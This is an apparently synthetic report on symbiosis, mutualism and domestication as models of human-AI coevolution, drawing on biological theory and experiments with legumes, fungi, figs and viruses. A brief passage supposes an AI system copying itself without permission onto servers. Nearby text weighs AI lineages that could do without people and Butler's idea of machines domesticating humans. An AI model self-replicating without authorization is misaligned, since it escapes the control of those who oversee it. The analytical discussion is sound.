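# Mutualism, symbiosis and domestication as models of human-AI coevolution

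## What symbiosis and domestication mean, and how they were applied to machines

Symbiosis, mutualism and domestication are biological terms for ways in which two species live together and change each other. Writers have applied them to people and machines since the nineteenth century, and biologists, philosophers and economists now apply them to people and artificial intelligence (AI). The comparison starts from mutual dependence, since people rely on AI systems for work and advice, and the systems depend on people to build, power, repair and copy them. Many older partnerships of this kind exist in nature, some good for both sides and some ruinous for one, and they may give some idea of how this one will turn out.

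### The basic terms

Symbiosis is a close, lasting association between two species. Biologists use the word even when the association is harmful, as between a dog and its tapeworm, though in everyday speech it implies that both sides gain. In mutualism, each partner survives or reproduces better than it would alone, as do apple trees and the bees that drink their nectar and carry their pollen. In parasitism, one partner gains and harms the other, as the tapeworm does. In commensalism, one gains and the other neither gains nor loses, which is roughly true of a barnacle and the whale it lives on. When one partner houses the other, the larger is called the host and the smaller the symbiont, so a cow is host to the gut microbes that break down the grass it eats.

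Dependence can be obligate or facultative. A head louse is an obligate partner because it cannot live without human hair. Red foxes are facultative partners because they maintain their numbers in the wild but reach higher densities near people, according to *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025). Dependence can also be one-sided, as it is with head lice, which people would be better off without.

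In coevolution, each of two lineages causes change in the other. Deep flowers favour moths with long tongues, and long-tongued moths favour deeper flowers.

A relationship is mutualistic if its net effect is to increase both partners' reproduction. *Evolving around humans*, the supplement to the paper by Lord and colleagues, points out that nobody can classify a relationship this way without measuring that effect on each partner. Cattle gave people food, but they most likely also gave people measles, which descends from a cattle virus and infected nearly every child until vaccines arrived. It is hard to work out whether keeping cattle increased human reproduction on balance.

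Coevolution is harder still to establish, because human genes would have to change in response to changes in the crop or animal. One of the best-known candidates is amylase, an enzyme that digests starch. Spengler, Tang and colleagues, in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (2025), call the extra amylase in the saliva of some farming populations one of the last clear cases. Lord and colleagues cite work that puts the selection hundreds of thousands of years before farming. The question is still open after ten thousand years of farming, and a few years of chatbots will not have changed the human genome, so any human response to AI so far is cultural. Some authors also call that coevolution, but Lord and colleagues think "codevelopment" would be less confusing.

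### Fitness and welfare

In biology, fitness is success in leaving descendants or copies. Welfare is how well an individual's life goes for that individual. Fitness can be high even when welfare is very poor. Dog breeders have favoured skeletons so deformed that some breeds rarely produce healthy pups without a vet, as Lord and colleagues note. Such a breed still spreads as long as buyers want the puppies and pay the vet, so its fitness stays high despite the harm to the dogs' bodies.

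Humans, livestock and pets now make up 94% of the mass of all mammals. By that measure, cattle have done very well from their association with people, but the figure doesn't measure their welfare.

Biologists define mutualism by fitness, so neither partner necessarily has a good life. Conversely, if AI made people happier and they had fewer children as a result, a biologist would have to count that as a loss for humans, though most people would not.

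### What counts as domestication

Under the older definition of domestication, animals are domestic if people control their feeding, safety and, above all, breeding. *What is domestication?* (Purugganan, 2022) gives a modern version, in which domestication arises from a specialised mutualism where one species controls the fitness of another to gain resources or services. The controlling species need not be human. Some ants farm fungi, and others keep aphids, small sap-sucking insects, for the sugary liquid they give off.

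The rival view treats domestication as evolution in response to people and the environments they make. Two groups put forward versions of it within days of each other in May 2025. Both reject control, intention and usefulness to humans as criteria, and there is evidence to support this. Between 76 and 83% of the world's dogs live outside direct human control. Chickens began as junglefowl drawn to rice fields, and more than five centuries passed before people regularly ate them.

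The two groups define domestication differently. Lord and colleagues separate the process, which is any evolution in response to a human-made niche, from the result. They call a population *domestic* only once it cannot sustain itself outside that niche, so that its deaths outnumber its births wherever it lives away from people. They place populations on a scale from those that thrive only where people are absent to those that cannot do without human disturbance, and only the last group counts as domestic. Spengler and colleagues reviewed dozens of published definitions, found nine recurring conditions, and kept two: the change must be heritable, and it must happen across a population. They therefore define domestication as any heritable change in a population's traits that results from interactions with humans. That includes the paper's readers, as they point out, along with garden weeds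 and birds at a feeder.

House cats and city pigeons show how much these standards differ. Lord and colleagues class about 98% of cats as domestic, including strays, because cats in their original range do not maintain their numbers away from people. In one survey of a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms, camera traps ran for 4,000 nights and photographed cats only at farms still in use. Australia is the exception, because cats there sustain themselves even in the Gibson Desert. City pigeons are harder to classify. They descend from birds that people once kept, but they now choose their own mates. Lord and colleagues count the house sparrow as domestic but do not classify the pigeon. By their standard, it would be domestic if flocks without access to buildings and scraps died out. For Spengler and colleagues, the pigeon is domesticated whatever happens to it next, because a lineage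 cannot evolve backwards.

| Population | Control of breeding, applied strictly | Lord and colleagues | Spengler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedigree cat | Domestic | Domestic | Domesticated |
| Farm cat that finds its own mates | Not domestic | Domestic | Domesticated |
| Cat in the Gibson Desert | Not domestic | Not domestic | Domesticated |
| City pigeon | Not domestic | Depends on whether it could persist without people | Domesticated |
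| Stabled horse | Domestic | Not domestic, since horses thrive without people | Domesticated |
| Bed bug | Not domestic | Probably domestic | Domesticated |

Most of the complaints were about the conclusions on horses and bed bugs. In *Dogs. Bedbugs. Corn. They all have this one thing in common* (Brookshire, 2025), the evolutionary biologist Eben Gering said that biologists already had a term, "obligate synanthrope", for a species that cannot do without human surroundings, and that he saw little use in renaming it. Lord answered that the point was to make the two terms equivalent.

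Spengler and Oliveira criticized the scheme at greater length in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'* (2026). They think it is too complicated to be widely adopted, and that "facultative mutualism" and "obligate mutualism" would serve the same purpose. Spengler also recalls cats deep in the forests of upstate New York, where coyotes have since returned and feral cats would now be rare. By the rule of Lord and colleagues, the coyotes' return made those cats more domestic even though the cats themselves hadn't changed.

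Some of these objections fail. Spengler and Oliveira object that bed bugs count as domestic while body lice do not, but Lord and colleagues do count body lice, which live in clothing, and exclude head lice, which live in hair. "Obligate mutualism" cannot replace Lord and colleagues' term either, because the bed bug is a parasite. The coyote example would be a fair objection if Lord and colleagues had not already accepted that a population's status can change when only its surroundings do. The two groups disagree about more than words, because Lord and colleagues ask what a population needs now, while Spengler and colleagues ask what has happened to it.

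The difference matters for AI. Suppose an AI system began to copy itself without permission, on servers that people build and power. It would no longer be domestic under a definition based on control, but by Lord and colleagues' test it would still be domestic, like a sewer rat, until it could do without the servers. The definitions also differ on whether people could end up as the domesticated party. Purugganan's wording allows for a non-human keeper. Lord and colleagues rule the idea out, since on their account humans make the niche and so cannot be more or less adapted to it. Applying their test to people kept by machines would require rewriting the definition around a machine-made niche. This report uses "domestication" to mean the evolution of one species under another's management, and leaves the question of breeding open.

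### Butler, Licklider and after

Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer in New Zealand, applied Darwin's ideas to machines four years after *On the Origin of Species* appeared. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter of 13 June 1863 to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, he proposed that machines descend from one another as species do, the watch from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and all machines ultimately from the lever. In his account, usefulness to people determines which machines persist, as natural selection does among animals. He predicted that machines would improve until they overtook their makers, and that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

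Samuel Butler professed not to mind the prospect of machines domesticating humans. He argued that people on the whole treat their animals kindly because they depend on them, and that machines would treat people kindly for the same reason. Machines, he wrote, would need humans to deliver their young, feed them, mend them when they were sick and recycle their dead.

The weak step in the argument is from dependence to kindness, since people depend on sheep and still eat them. Butler saw this difficulty and replied that machines cannot eat us, and that eating meat has added more to animals' happiness than it has taken away. It is hard to tell how serious he was. Human dependence on sheep has reliably kept them numerous, which amounts to evolutionary fitness, but the argument depends on their welfare.

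In Butler's account, the arrangement lasts only while machines need people to reproduce, and he wavered over whether that need would end. He wrote that the birth of machines would always remain in human hands, but a few lines later he allowed that machines might eventually grow reproductive organs of their own, that people would be delighted to help, and that machines already took part in making machines. If machines could reproduce without people, then by his own reasoning the ground for kindness would be gone. Butler ends the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately, and adds that if this is impossible, the servitude has already begun.

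*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of such ideas, follows Butler to a second letter in July 1865 and describes him as wrestling with the subject for the rest of his career. His picture was less flattering by 1872, when, in *The Book of the Machines*, part of his novel *Erewhon*, he wonders whether man might become a sort of parasite upon the machines, "an affectionate machine-tickling aphid". The joke mixes two relationships, since a parasite lives at its host's expense, whereas the aphids that ants tend are closer to livestock. Just before this passage, Butler suggests that a man is already such a swarm of parasites that his body may be more theirs than his.

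The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who became one of the founders of interactive computing, opens *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) with the fig tree and the one species of wasp that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, whose larvae live in the fig's ovary and depend on it for food. Licklider hoped people and computers would form an equally close partnership, with a firm division of labour. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work that prepares the way for insight.

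Licklider's analogy with the fig and its wasp is weak, because each species needs the other to reproduce and reproduction plays no part in his scheme. He kept the closeness and mutual usefulness but left out the evolution. That was reasonable for a proposal about computer design, but it means that nothing known about how mutualisms arise or collapse applies to it.

Farmer and Belin returned to the subject of reproduction in a 1991 essay on artificial life. According to the summary in Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), the first artificial life-forms would depend on humans to reproduce and evolve, in a symbiotic relationship that could later give way to autonomous systems able to modify themselves. Farmer and Belin concluded that people should act early to shape that evolution, while they still could. Their argument has the same structure as Butler's,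 but it centres on the limited time people have to act.

Such a comparison is more than a figure of speech only if there are two lineages whose members reproduce and pass on their differences, each lineage affects how well the other reproduces, and at least one depends on the other. Figs and fig wasps meet these conditions, but Licklider's operator and computer do not.

For present-day AI, the case is mixed. An AI lineage is a family of systems that passes its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training methods or policies to its successors. Lo and Zhao, whose paper puts Butler's conjecture into a mathematical model, point out that such lineages copy themselves through deployment and through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. They vary through training, and they compete for computing power, capital and attention. They clearly depend on people. It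 is less clear that AI affects how many descendants people leave, which Lo and Zhao assume in their model.

A more ambitious version of the idea merges the two partners into one. On 17 and 18 September 2026, a working group met at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems in New Mexico, to discuss symbiogenesis, the merging of separate organisms into a new form of life. The textbook example is the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell's energy and began as a free-living bacterium. James Evans of the University of Chicago, one of the organisers, says in the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* that symbiogenesis lets us think of AI as something that "in some sense becomes part of us". Taken literally, this would require humans and AI to reproduce as one organism, not just depend on each other.

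The group included biologists, philosophers, computer and social scientists and a historian of science fiction. It plans to publish a position paper, and some members are seeking money for research on human-AI "centaur" systems. Evans calls the approach promising, but he helped organise the meeting, and outsiders cannot judge the approach until the paper is published. Google paid for part of the meeting, and two of the four organisers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Alice Guan, work there.

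## Theory: what keeps two species cooperating

Two species can both gain from living together and still stop cooperating. Suppose a gut bacterium makes a vitamin its host needs. Making the vitamin uses energy, so a strain that stops making it grows faster, and its host stays healthy as long as neighbouring bacteria keep making it. This is the free-rider problem. Unless something counters it, the free riders crowd out the helpers, and eventually the host gets so little from its bacteria that feeding them no longer benefits it. The mutual benefit doesn't prevent this, because natural selection favours strains that outgrow their rivals in the same host.

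Darwin recognised that natural selection could not favour a trait in one species solely for the good of another, yet cooperation between species is common. In *The evolution of cooperation* (2004), Joel Sachs and colleagues sort the explanations for cooperation into three groups. Help can be a by-product of what the helper does for itself, benefit relatives that carry the same genes, or go to partners that give something back.

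### When helping pays

Cooperation is easiest to explain when one species benefits from a by-product of what the other already does. Cattle stir up insects as they graze, and egrets follow them and eat the insects. This takes no extra effort from the cow, so it would gain nothing by free-riding. But the egret has no way to keep the cow moving, so it loses its supply of insects whenever the cow stands still.

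Costly help needs a return. Suppose helping costs the symbiont *c* and is worth *b* to the host, and a share *s* of that benefit comes back to the helper or to copies of its genes. Selection favours helping when

*s* × *b* > *c*.

If helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives the host 5, a return share of 0.5 gives the helper back 2.5, for a net gain of 1.5. If many strains share the host and the return share is only 0.05, the helper gets back 0.25 and loses 0.75 overall. The host gains the same amount in both cases. The helper breaks even at a return share of 0.2.

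In Kevin Foster and Tom Wenseleers's 2006 general model of mutualism, cooperation requires a high ratio of benefit to cost, close relatedness among the symbionts in a host, and a lasting attachment between the two species. Relatedness and attachment both favor cooperation by raising *s*. Sharp and Foster (2022), in *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes*, explain relatedness with a simple case. If a host carries one strain, every cell that benefits also bears the cost. If it carries ten equally common strains picked at random, a cell shares its strain with only one cell in ten, so relatedness is 0.1. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, a helper would then get back at most 0.5.

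Staying together matters because a symbiont that helps its host benefits only later, once the host has grown or recovered. If the symbiont leaves before then, the benefit goes to whichever symbionts arrive next. If the two stay together, each depends on how well the other does, and this can be enough to keep them cooperating. In *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, one plant trades with one fungus on its roots. A partner that gives more makes the other grow larger, and the larger partner then has more to trade in the next round. The mutualism was stable in this model with no mechanism against cheating.

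Sharp and Foster reach the opposite conclusion about the human gut because their assumptions differ. The plant has a single fungus, while the gut holds competing strains that reproduce within hours in a host whose generation lasts about thirty years. Free riders therefore have tens of thousands of generations to outgrow helpers before the host reproduces, and in Sharp and Foster's model cooperation collapses even when relatedness is fairly high. A single fixed value of *s* is too optimistic for a long-lived host, because the helpers may be gone by the time the benefit returns.

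Vertical transmission, in which symbionts pass from a host to its offspring, aligns the reproductive interests of host and symbiont more closely, because the symbionts have descendants only if the host does. Usually only a few symbionts pass to each offspring, so those in any one host also tend to be close relatives.

A shared fate can make a symbiont useful to its host without making the host any more generous. *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* models pairs in which neither side can live alone. Selection among hosts can push the symbionts towards cooperation, but the symbionts cannot push the host in the same way. This is partly due to the model's design, in which all the symbionts in a host cell share the same host, so its generosity gives none of them an advantage over the others. But the paper also argues that it is hard to see how the reverse could work, because selection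 among hosts ultimately determines which symbionts survive.

### Choosing partners and punishing them

When too little of the benefit a symbiont provides to its host returns to the symbiont automatically, the host can direct more benefit to the symbionts that help. It can do this through partner choice, by associating more with better partners or rewarding them more, or through sanctions, by reducing the rewards of worse partners.

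Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein described partner choice in the 1990s as a biological market, in which the terms of trade depend on supply and demand. Some ants, for example, guard caterpillars against parasites and feed on a sugary liquid the caterpillars secrete. Caterpillars that offer more do better when ants are scarce, because those that offer little go unguarded, and ants that accept less do better when caterpillars are scarce. Such a market rewards generosity only where possible partners differ in what they offer and the chooser can detect the difference and switch to another partner without losing too much.

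A sanction can be added to the earlier sum. Suppose the host detects a free rider with probability *d* and takes 2 from it when it does. The free rider then expects to lose 2*d*. If *d* is above 0.5, this loss is greater than what a helper gives up by helping, so the sanction alone makes helping the better strategy. If helpers also get back 0.25 from the host's better health, *d* only has to exceed 0.375.

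Mistakes weaken the sanction. If a host punishes 60% of free riders but also 20% of helpers, the expected loss for free riders is only 0.8 greater than for helpers, which is less than the 1 that helpers give up by helping. Biologists have measured sanctions in experiments. Mohseni (2026) derives a condition of the same form for AI in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*.

When Sharp and Foster let the host evolve control over its symbionts, cooperation usually recovered. Rapid bacterial reproduction now helped, because the host could select against free riders in each bacterial generation. But host control failed in two situations.

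Sharp and Foster's model had two situations in which hosts evolved to stop controlling their symbionts and cooperation collapsed. In the first, symbionts could keep the feature that the host rewarded while giving less help, and they quickly evolved to do so, which made control ineffective. This can happen because an immune system cannot detect helpfulness itself and instead responds to features such as flagella, the whip-like structures with which bacteria swim. In the second, no uncooperative strains arrived from outside and every symbiont became cooperative, so control was still a burden on the host but no longer brought any benefit. A steady supply of bad partners, including germs that cause disease, therefore helps keep the host's defences in place.

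Jäger, Schurr and Allhoff (2025), in *From friend to foe and back*, model a partner that evolves to give the host more or less, and a host that evolves to discriminate more or less sharply between good and bad partners. If the host doesn't discriminate at all, selection always pushes the partner towards giving less. If it does, the pair can settle into either a mutualism with a fairly discriminating host or an antagonism in which the host discriminates little. If the cost of helping or of discriminating rises gradually, the mutualism holds up to a threshold and then breaks down into antagonism. Lowering the costs again does not restore it.

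Such models can prove that certain conditions are sufficient for cooperation, but they cannot show which conditions hold for a given pair of species, because a stable mutualism looks much the same whether a shared fate, a market or a sanction maintains it. To tell these apart, biologists have to measure how much helping reduces the helper's fitness, how much of the benefit returns to the helper and what happens to free riders. In *Game Structures in Mutualistic Interactions*, Bshary and Bronstein start from the evidence and ask what kind of models biologists need.

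### The Red King effect

The mechanisms that preserve a mutualism do not determine how the two species divide its benefits. Bergstrom and Lachmann found in *The Red King Effect* (2003) that the slower-evolving species is likely to get the larger share. Biologists had generally expected the faster-evolving species to do better, as it does when predators and prey evolve against each other, a pattern they call the Red Queen effect.

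Their argument rests on a simple game, restated in Gokhale and Traulsen's *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (2013). Members of two species meet in pairs, and each is either generous or selfish. If both are selfish, both get 0. If only one is generous, it gets 1 and its selfish partner gets 2. If both are generous, they split the cost and get 1.5 each. Each therefore does best by choosing the opposite of its partner's strategy. In each species, the strategy that does better than average spreads.

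With these payoffs, selfish individuals do better than generous ones when more than two-thirds of the other species are generous, and worse when fewer are. One species eventually becomes entirely generous and the other entirely selfish. Which species becomes the generous one depends on how many individuals in each are generous at the start and on how fast each species evolves.

If fewer than two-thirds of each species are generous at first, selection favours generosity in both. The faster-evolving species passes two-thirds first. Selection then favours selfishness in the slower one, which ends up with the payoff of 2. If more than two-thirds of each are generous at first, selection favours selfishness in both, and the faster species gets the 2 because it becomes selfish first.

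Low-generosity starts are more common, covering four-ninths of a square chart of all possible starting points, while high-generosity starts cover one-ninth. In the remaining four-ninths, one species is already ahead and the speed of evolution makes no difference. A species that evolves vastly more slowly than the other therefore wins from two-thirds of all starting points.

Bergstrom said in the University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002), "Species that evolve fast give in more to pressure than species that evolve slowly." If the ants are slow to look for a better deal, they eventually evolve to accept less, but if the caterpillars are slow to accept worse terms, the ants give way. In a companion chapter, Bergstrom and Lachmann compare slow evolution to having one's hands tied in a negotiation, which makes a threat to refuse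 more credible. Bergstrom did not expect natural selection to favour slow evolution for this reason, and he thought much more work was needed to learn how important the effect is in nature.

A second model gives the slow species a more secure advantage. *A Slowly Evolving Host Moves First in Symbiotic Interactions* (Damore and Gore, 2011) models hosts that each carry their own population of symbionts. If the symbionts evolve much faster, they adapt to whatever their host does, and the result is the same as if the host had moved first. In the game above, a host that moves first can be selfish, and its symbionts then do best by being generous. But in an antagonistic relationship, moving first is a handicap, because a parasite can adapt to a defence that the host is slow to change.

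### What reverses it

The number of partners can reverse the effect. Gokhale and Traulsen used the same payoffs and had one species evolve eight times more slowly, but individuals met in groups of twenty instead of pairs. One generous individual can produce the benefit for the whole group, so the threshold falls from two-thirds to about 6%. Selection then favours selfishness in both species from almost every starting point, and the faster-evolving species wins.

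Gao, Li and Wang (2015) found in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* that a large enough collective reward for cooperating returns the advantage to the slower-evolving species. In their simulations, a slow-evolving host also had the advantage when it interacted with many fast-evolving symbionts, but the symbionts did better when many hosts interacted with many symbionts. Even when both species evolved at the same rate, the one with fewer participants in each encounter gained more.

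Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, distinguished four reasons a species can evolve faster. It can have shorter generations, a higher mutation rate, stronger selection because more is at stake in each encounter, or a larger population, which reduces the effect of chance. They varied one factor at a time, for two values of *k*, the payoff each side gets when both are generous. In Bergstrom and Lachmann's main example, *k* is 1.5. If *k* is below 1, two generous partners interfere with each other, as when both do the same job and leave another undone. The table shows which species gained.

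| Why one species is faster | *k* = 0.5, short run | *k* = 0.5, long run | *k* = 1.5, short run | *k* = 1.5, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter generations | Faster | Neither | Slower | Neither |
| More mutation | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Stronger selection | Faster | Slower | Slower | Faster |
| Larger population | Faster | Slower | Slower | Faster |

The short run here is 50 generations, by which time a pair has usually settled into one arrangement. Over thousands of generations, rare mutations move the pair out of that arrangement, and the outcome depends on which species changes strategy more easily. When *k* is 1.5, a species under weak selection drifts more easily out of the selfish strategy that benefits it, so its early advantage becomes a disadvantage. In large populations under strong selection, these changes can take so long that only the short-run result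 matters.

Repeated interactions may also favour the species that evolves more slowly. *The Evolution of Extortion* (2012) reports that strategies that extort a partner over many rounds can emerge in the slower of two populations, and suggests that hosts could enslave the symbionts inside them in this way.

### If AI changes faster than people

Developers replace AI models within months, while laws and working habits often take years to change. Taken at face value, the Red King effect predicts that people would get the larger share of the benefits. AI lineages would adapt to what people accept, because people would be too slow to adapt to what AI offers.

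Humans would adapt through culture, but the effect does not depend on genes. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) applies it to junior and senior researchers who learn which rules for listing authors suit them. In that model, the juniors have less at stake, so they change more slowly and can draw the seniors towards the rule the juniors prefer. The same reasoning could reverse the prediction for AI, because someone whose job depends on an AI system has a lot at stake and may adapt quickly, while the loss of one user barely affects the AI lineage.

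The prediction also changes with the details of the game. One model may serve millions of people, and one person may use several models, so a pairwise game is a poor guide. Frequent releases resemble short generations, which Veller and colleagues found made no long-run difference. Competition for customers is closer to strong selection, which can help or hurt the faster side, depending on payoffs that nobody has measured.

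A more basic problem is the assumption that two selfish partners get a payoff of 0. The slow side wins because the fast side loses everything if neither gives way. An AI lineage that could get its electricity, chips and repairs without people would not face that loss, so human slowness would put no pressure on it to give way. Developers can also foresee how people will react and plan around it, whereas the species in these models only follow whichever strategy is currently doing better.

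## Experiments on how hosts choose, punish and control partners

In models, sanctions keep symbionts cooperating only if the host detects free riders and harms them more than free riding benefits them. Biologists have tested whether real hosts do this, most thoroughly in legumes such as soybeans and peas. Legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in small root swellings called nodules. The bacteria fix nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them sugars. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could use to reproduce, and several strains usually share a plant, so free riders that fix little should spread. They are common in some soils, but they haven't replaced the strains that fix more.

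### Soybeans and their root bacteria

In a 2003 test of whether soybeans punish free riding, Toby Kiers and three colleagues made a normally helpful strain of bacteria stop fixing nitrogen. They replaced the normal air around the roots (about four-fifths nitrogen) with argon and oxygen containing only a trace of nitrogen. They estimated that this cut fixation to about 1% of normal. They used a single strain because a good strain and a bad one would differ in many ways, and the plant might respond to any of those differences.

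They did this at three scales. First they gave the whole root systems of 11 pairs of plants either air or argon. Then they split the roots of 12 plants between two chambers, one with air and one with argon. Finally they enclosed two nodules of equal size on the same plant and gave one of them argon for ten days. The bacteria that could not fix nitrogen were less numerous at every scale, and their reproductive success fell by about half. They also survived less well in sand over the next five months.

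The whole-plant result is the weakest of the three, since a plant with no source of nitrogen has less to give any of its bacteria. The other two experiments rule out this explanation because both treatments were applied to the same plant. The plant put more growth into the nodules that supplied nitrogen and, in the split-root test, into the roots on that side. The bacteria in argon might also have run short of nitrogen, but the team calculated that even 1% of normal fixation would have let them quadruple their numbers in ten days.

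The plant seems to punish non-fixing bacteria by restricting their oxygen. Within 48 hours the oxygen level inside the non-fixing nodules fell, and the nodules let less oxygen through. A shortage of sugar would have raised the oxygen level, because bacteria with less sugar to burn use less oxygen. Other legumes may do more than restrict oxygen. Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, report that a relative of alfalfa represses symbiotic functions and activates its defences when its bacteria stop contributing.

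In argon, the enzyme that fixes nitrogen keeps running and gives off hydrogen instead, so these bacteria probably saved less energy than a true free rider would. The experiment measured the penalty for free riding but not the gain. If the penalty halves reproduction, free riding benefits only strains whose energy savings would otherwise more than double their reproduction.

Many poor strains still fix some nitrogen, so in a follow-up Kiers and two colleagues (2006) set fixation at about 1, 17, 33, 50 and 100% of its potential. The bacteria's fitness rose with the amount of nitrogen they fixed. Sanctions were harsher when the plants also received nitrate, which reduced their need for the bacteria.

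Legumes may depend on sanctions because they are poor at choosing partners in advance. For *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, researchers made a mutant strain identical to a helpful one except that it could not fix nitrogen. Pea plants could not tell the two strains apart beforehand and formed nodules with both.

A free rider can escape punishment by sharing a nodule with a helper, because cutting off the oxygen affects every bacterium inside. Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012) point out that sanctions work best when each compartment holds one symbiont, or when the host can target individuals within it. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions*, a conference abstract, reports that mixed nodules are common in wild lupines. Finding out which strain does better in them is hard. When the pea researchers stained the two strains different colours,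 the helpful strain seemed to fill 31% of a mixed nodule with one marker and 75% with the other.

Free riding may also be rarer than theory suggests. *Scent of a Symbiont*, a review of the genetics of this partnership, describes a meta-analysis in which the fitness of plants and bacteria mostly rose and fell together. Mutations that helped the bacteria at the plant's expense were rare. Sanctions may still be important, since they could produce the same pattern. If a plant starves bacteria that serve it badly, bacterial mutations that harm the plant will tend to harm the bacteria too.

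### Plants and fungi that reward each other

The bacteria in a nodule cannot retaliate against the plant. Discover's *The world's biggest market and it's underground* likens them to slaves or pets, and contrasts them with mycorrhizal fungi, which grow on plant roots and trade minerals such as phosphorus for sugars. One plant usually trades with several fungi and one fungus with several plants, so either side can trade with other partners instead.

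Kiers, Duhamel and colleagues, in *Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis*, tested both directions of the trade between plants and fungi in 2011. They gave plants labelled carbon and traced where it went, and more of it reached the fungi that supplied more phosphorus. They then offered the fungi roots that provided different amounts of sugar, and the fungi passed more phosphorus to the roots that provided more.

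Alastair Fitter, a plant ecologist who was not involved in the study, told The Scientist that the finding overturned the widely accepted view that the plant controls the symbiosis. In Newswise's *Study explores the roots of cooperation between plants and fungi*, one of the study's co-authors compared the arrangement to a market economy with competing partners on both sides. Theorists call this a biological market, and in this one the plant, though larger, shares control with the fungi.

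The paper's title claims more than the experiment showed, though. Tracing the rewards shows that each partner gives more to those that give more, but not that the mutualism would collapse if they didn't. In the model in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, a plant and a fungus kept cooperating without any partner choice. To find out whether real plants need partner choice, biologists would have to remove the plants' ability to discriminate between fungi, then follow both partners for many generations.

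### Figs that drop their fruit

The relationship between fig trees and their wasps, Licklider's model of a close partnership, includes free riders. A fig is a hollow cluster of flowers. A female wasp crawls in, pollinates some of the flowers, lays eggs in some, and dies inside. In many species, each flower then produces either a seed or a young wasp.

Fig species differ in how much work wasps must do to pollinate them. In passively pollinated species, the fig's many male flowers dust wasps with pollen as they leave, without any effort by the wasps. In actively pollinated species, the wasp collects pollen with her front legs, packs it into pockets on her thorax and later spreads it over the flowers. Active pollination lets the tree produce less pollen, but it also lets the wasp skip collecting and spreading it.

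Jandér and Herre (2010), in *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, studied six fig species near the Panama Canal, two pollinated passively and four actively. To produce wasps without pollen, they opened nearly ripe figs and removed the male flowers before the female wasps emerged. They bagged twigs to keep other wasps out and put a single wasp, with or without pollen, into each fig. They recorded which figs the trees dropped, killing all the larvae inside, and how many young wasps emerged from the rest.

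In the two passively pollinated fig species, wasps without pollen left as many offspring as wasps with it. In the other four, they left fewer, though the size of the reduction varied greatly. Jandér and Herre also checked wild wasps for pollen and counted how often a wasp was alone in her fig.

| Actively pollinated fig | Offspring of a pollen-free wasp, compared with a pollinating one | Wild wasps without pollen | Wasps alone in their fig |
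|---|---|---|---|
| *Ficus citrifolia* | 0.14% | 0.3% | 52% |
| *Ficus nymphaefolia* | 16% | 0.3% | 24% |
| *Ficus obtusifolia* | 44% | 1% | 71% |
| *Ficus popenoei* | 67% | 5% | 7% |

Free riders were most common where sanctions were weakest. All 2,151 wild wasps from the passively pollinated species carried pollen, which fits the idea that free riding appears only where helping takes effort.

Jandér and Herre assigned wasps to figs at random, so their experiment is good evidence that the missing pollen caused the loss of offspring. The link between sanctions and free riding in the wild is less certain. The correlation is almost perfect (−0.996), but it comes from only four species. Wasps are also alone in a fig less often in *Ficus popenoei* than in the other species, so a wasp without pollen usually shares her fig with others that pollinate it. Being alone did not predict free riding across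 the four species, but four are too few to separate this explanation from sanctions. It is also unknown whether daughters inherit the failure to carry pollen. If they don't, sanctions cannot have made it rarer by natural selection.

A later study, *Discriminative host sanctions in a fig-wasp mutualism* (2014), examined when the penalty begins in another fig species, *Ficus racemosa*. The penalty begins soon after the wasp lays her eggs and affects her daughters, which would otherwise fly off and found the next generation.

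This evidence doesn't show that sanctions evolved to discipline partners. Plants generally drop unpollinated flowers, and Jandér and Herre think the fig's sanctions are probably a modification of that response, which directs resources to the most productive figs. Jandér and her co-authors (2016) extend the point to other mutualisms, in which hosts often reuse existing ways of moving resources away from unproductive tissue.

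A wasp loses her young whatever the sanction's origin, but the origin may affect how long the sanction lasts. In Sharp and Foster's model, hosts gave up control once every symbiont cooperated, because control had become a burden with no benefit. If dropping a poor fig saves a tree resources, the tree gains immediately and may keep dropping such figs even when free riders are rare. However, a fig without seeds can still be worth keeping, because the wasps that emerge from it may carry the tree's pollen elsewhere.

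### Changing how partners pass between hosts

Some experimenters have changed how the symbiont reaches its next host rather than what it gives. Jim Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice did this with viruses that infect bacteria in *Selection of Benevolence in a Host-Parasite System* (1991). Their viruses slowed the growth of infected cells without killing them. The milder viruses outcompeted the more harmful ones when infection could pass only from a cell to its daughter cells, but the more harmful ones did better when the viruses could also infect new cells.

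Sachs and Wilcox (2005), in *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, tested how the route of transmission affects algae that live inside a jellyfish. The jellyfish normally picks up these algae from seawater. In one treatment, the algae passed only from parent to offspring, while in the other they spread between hosts by infection. The infectious algae came to multiply faster inside the jellyfish and to leave it in greater numbers, and their hosts grew less and produced fewer young.

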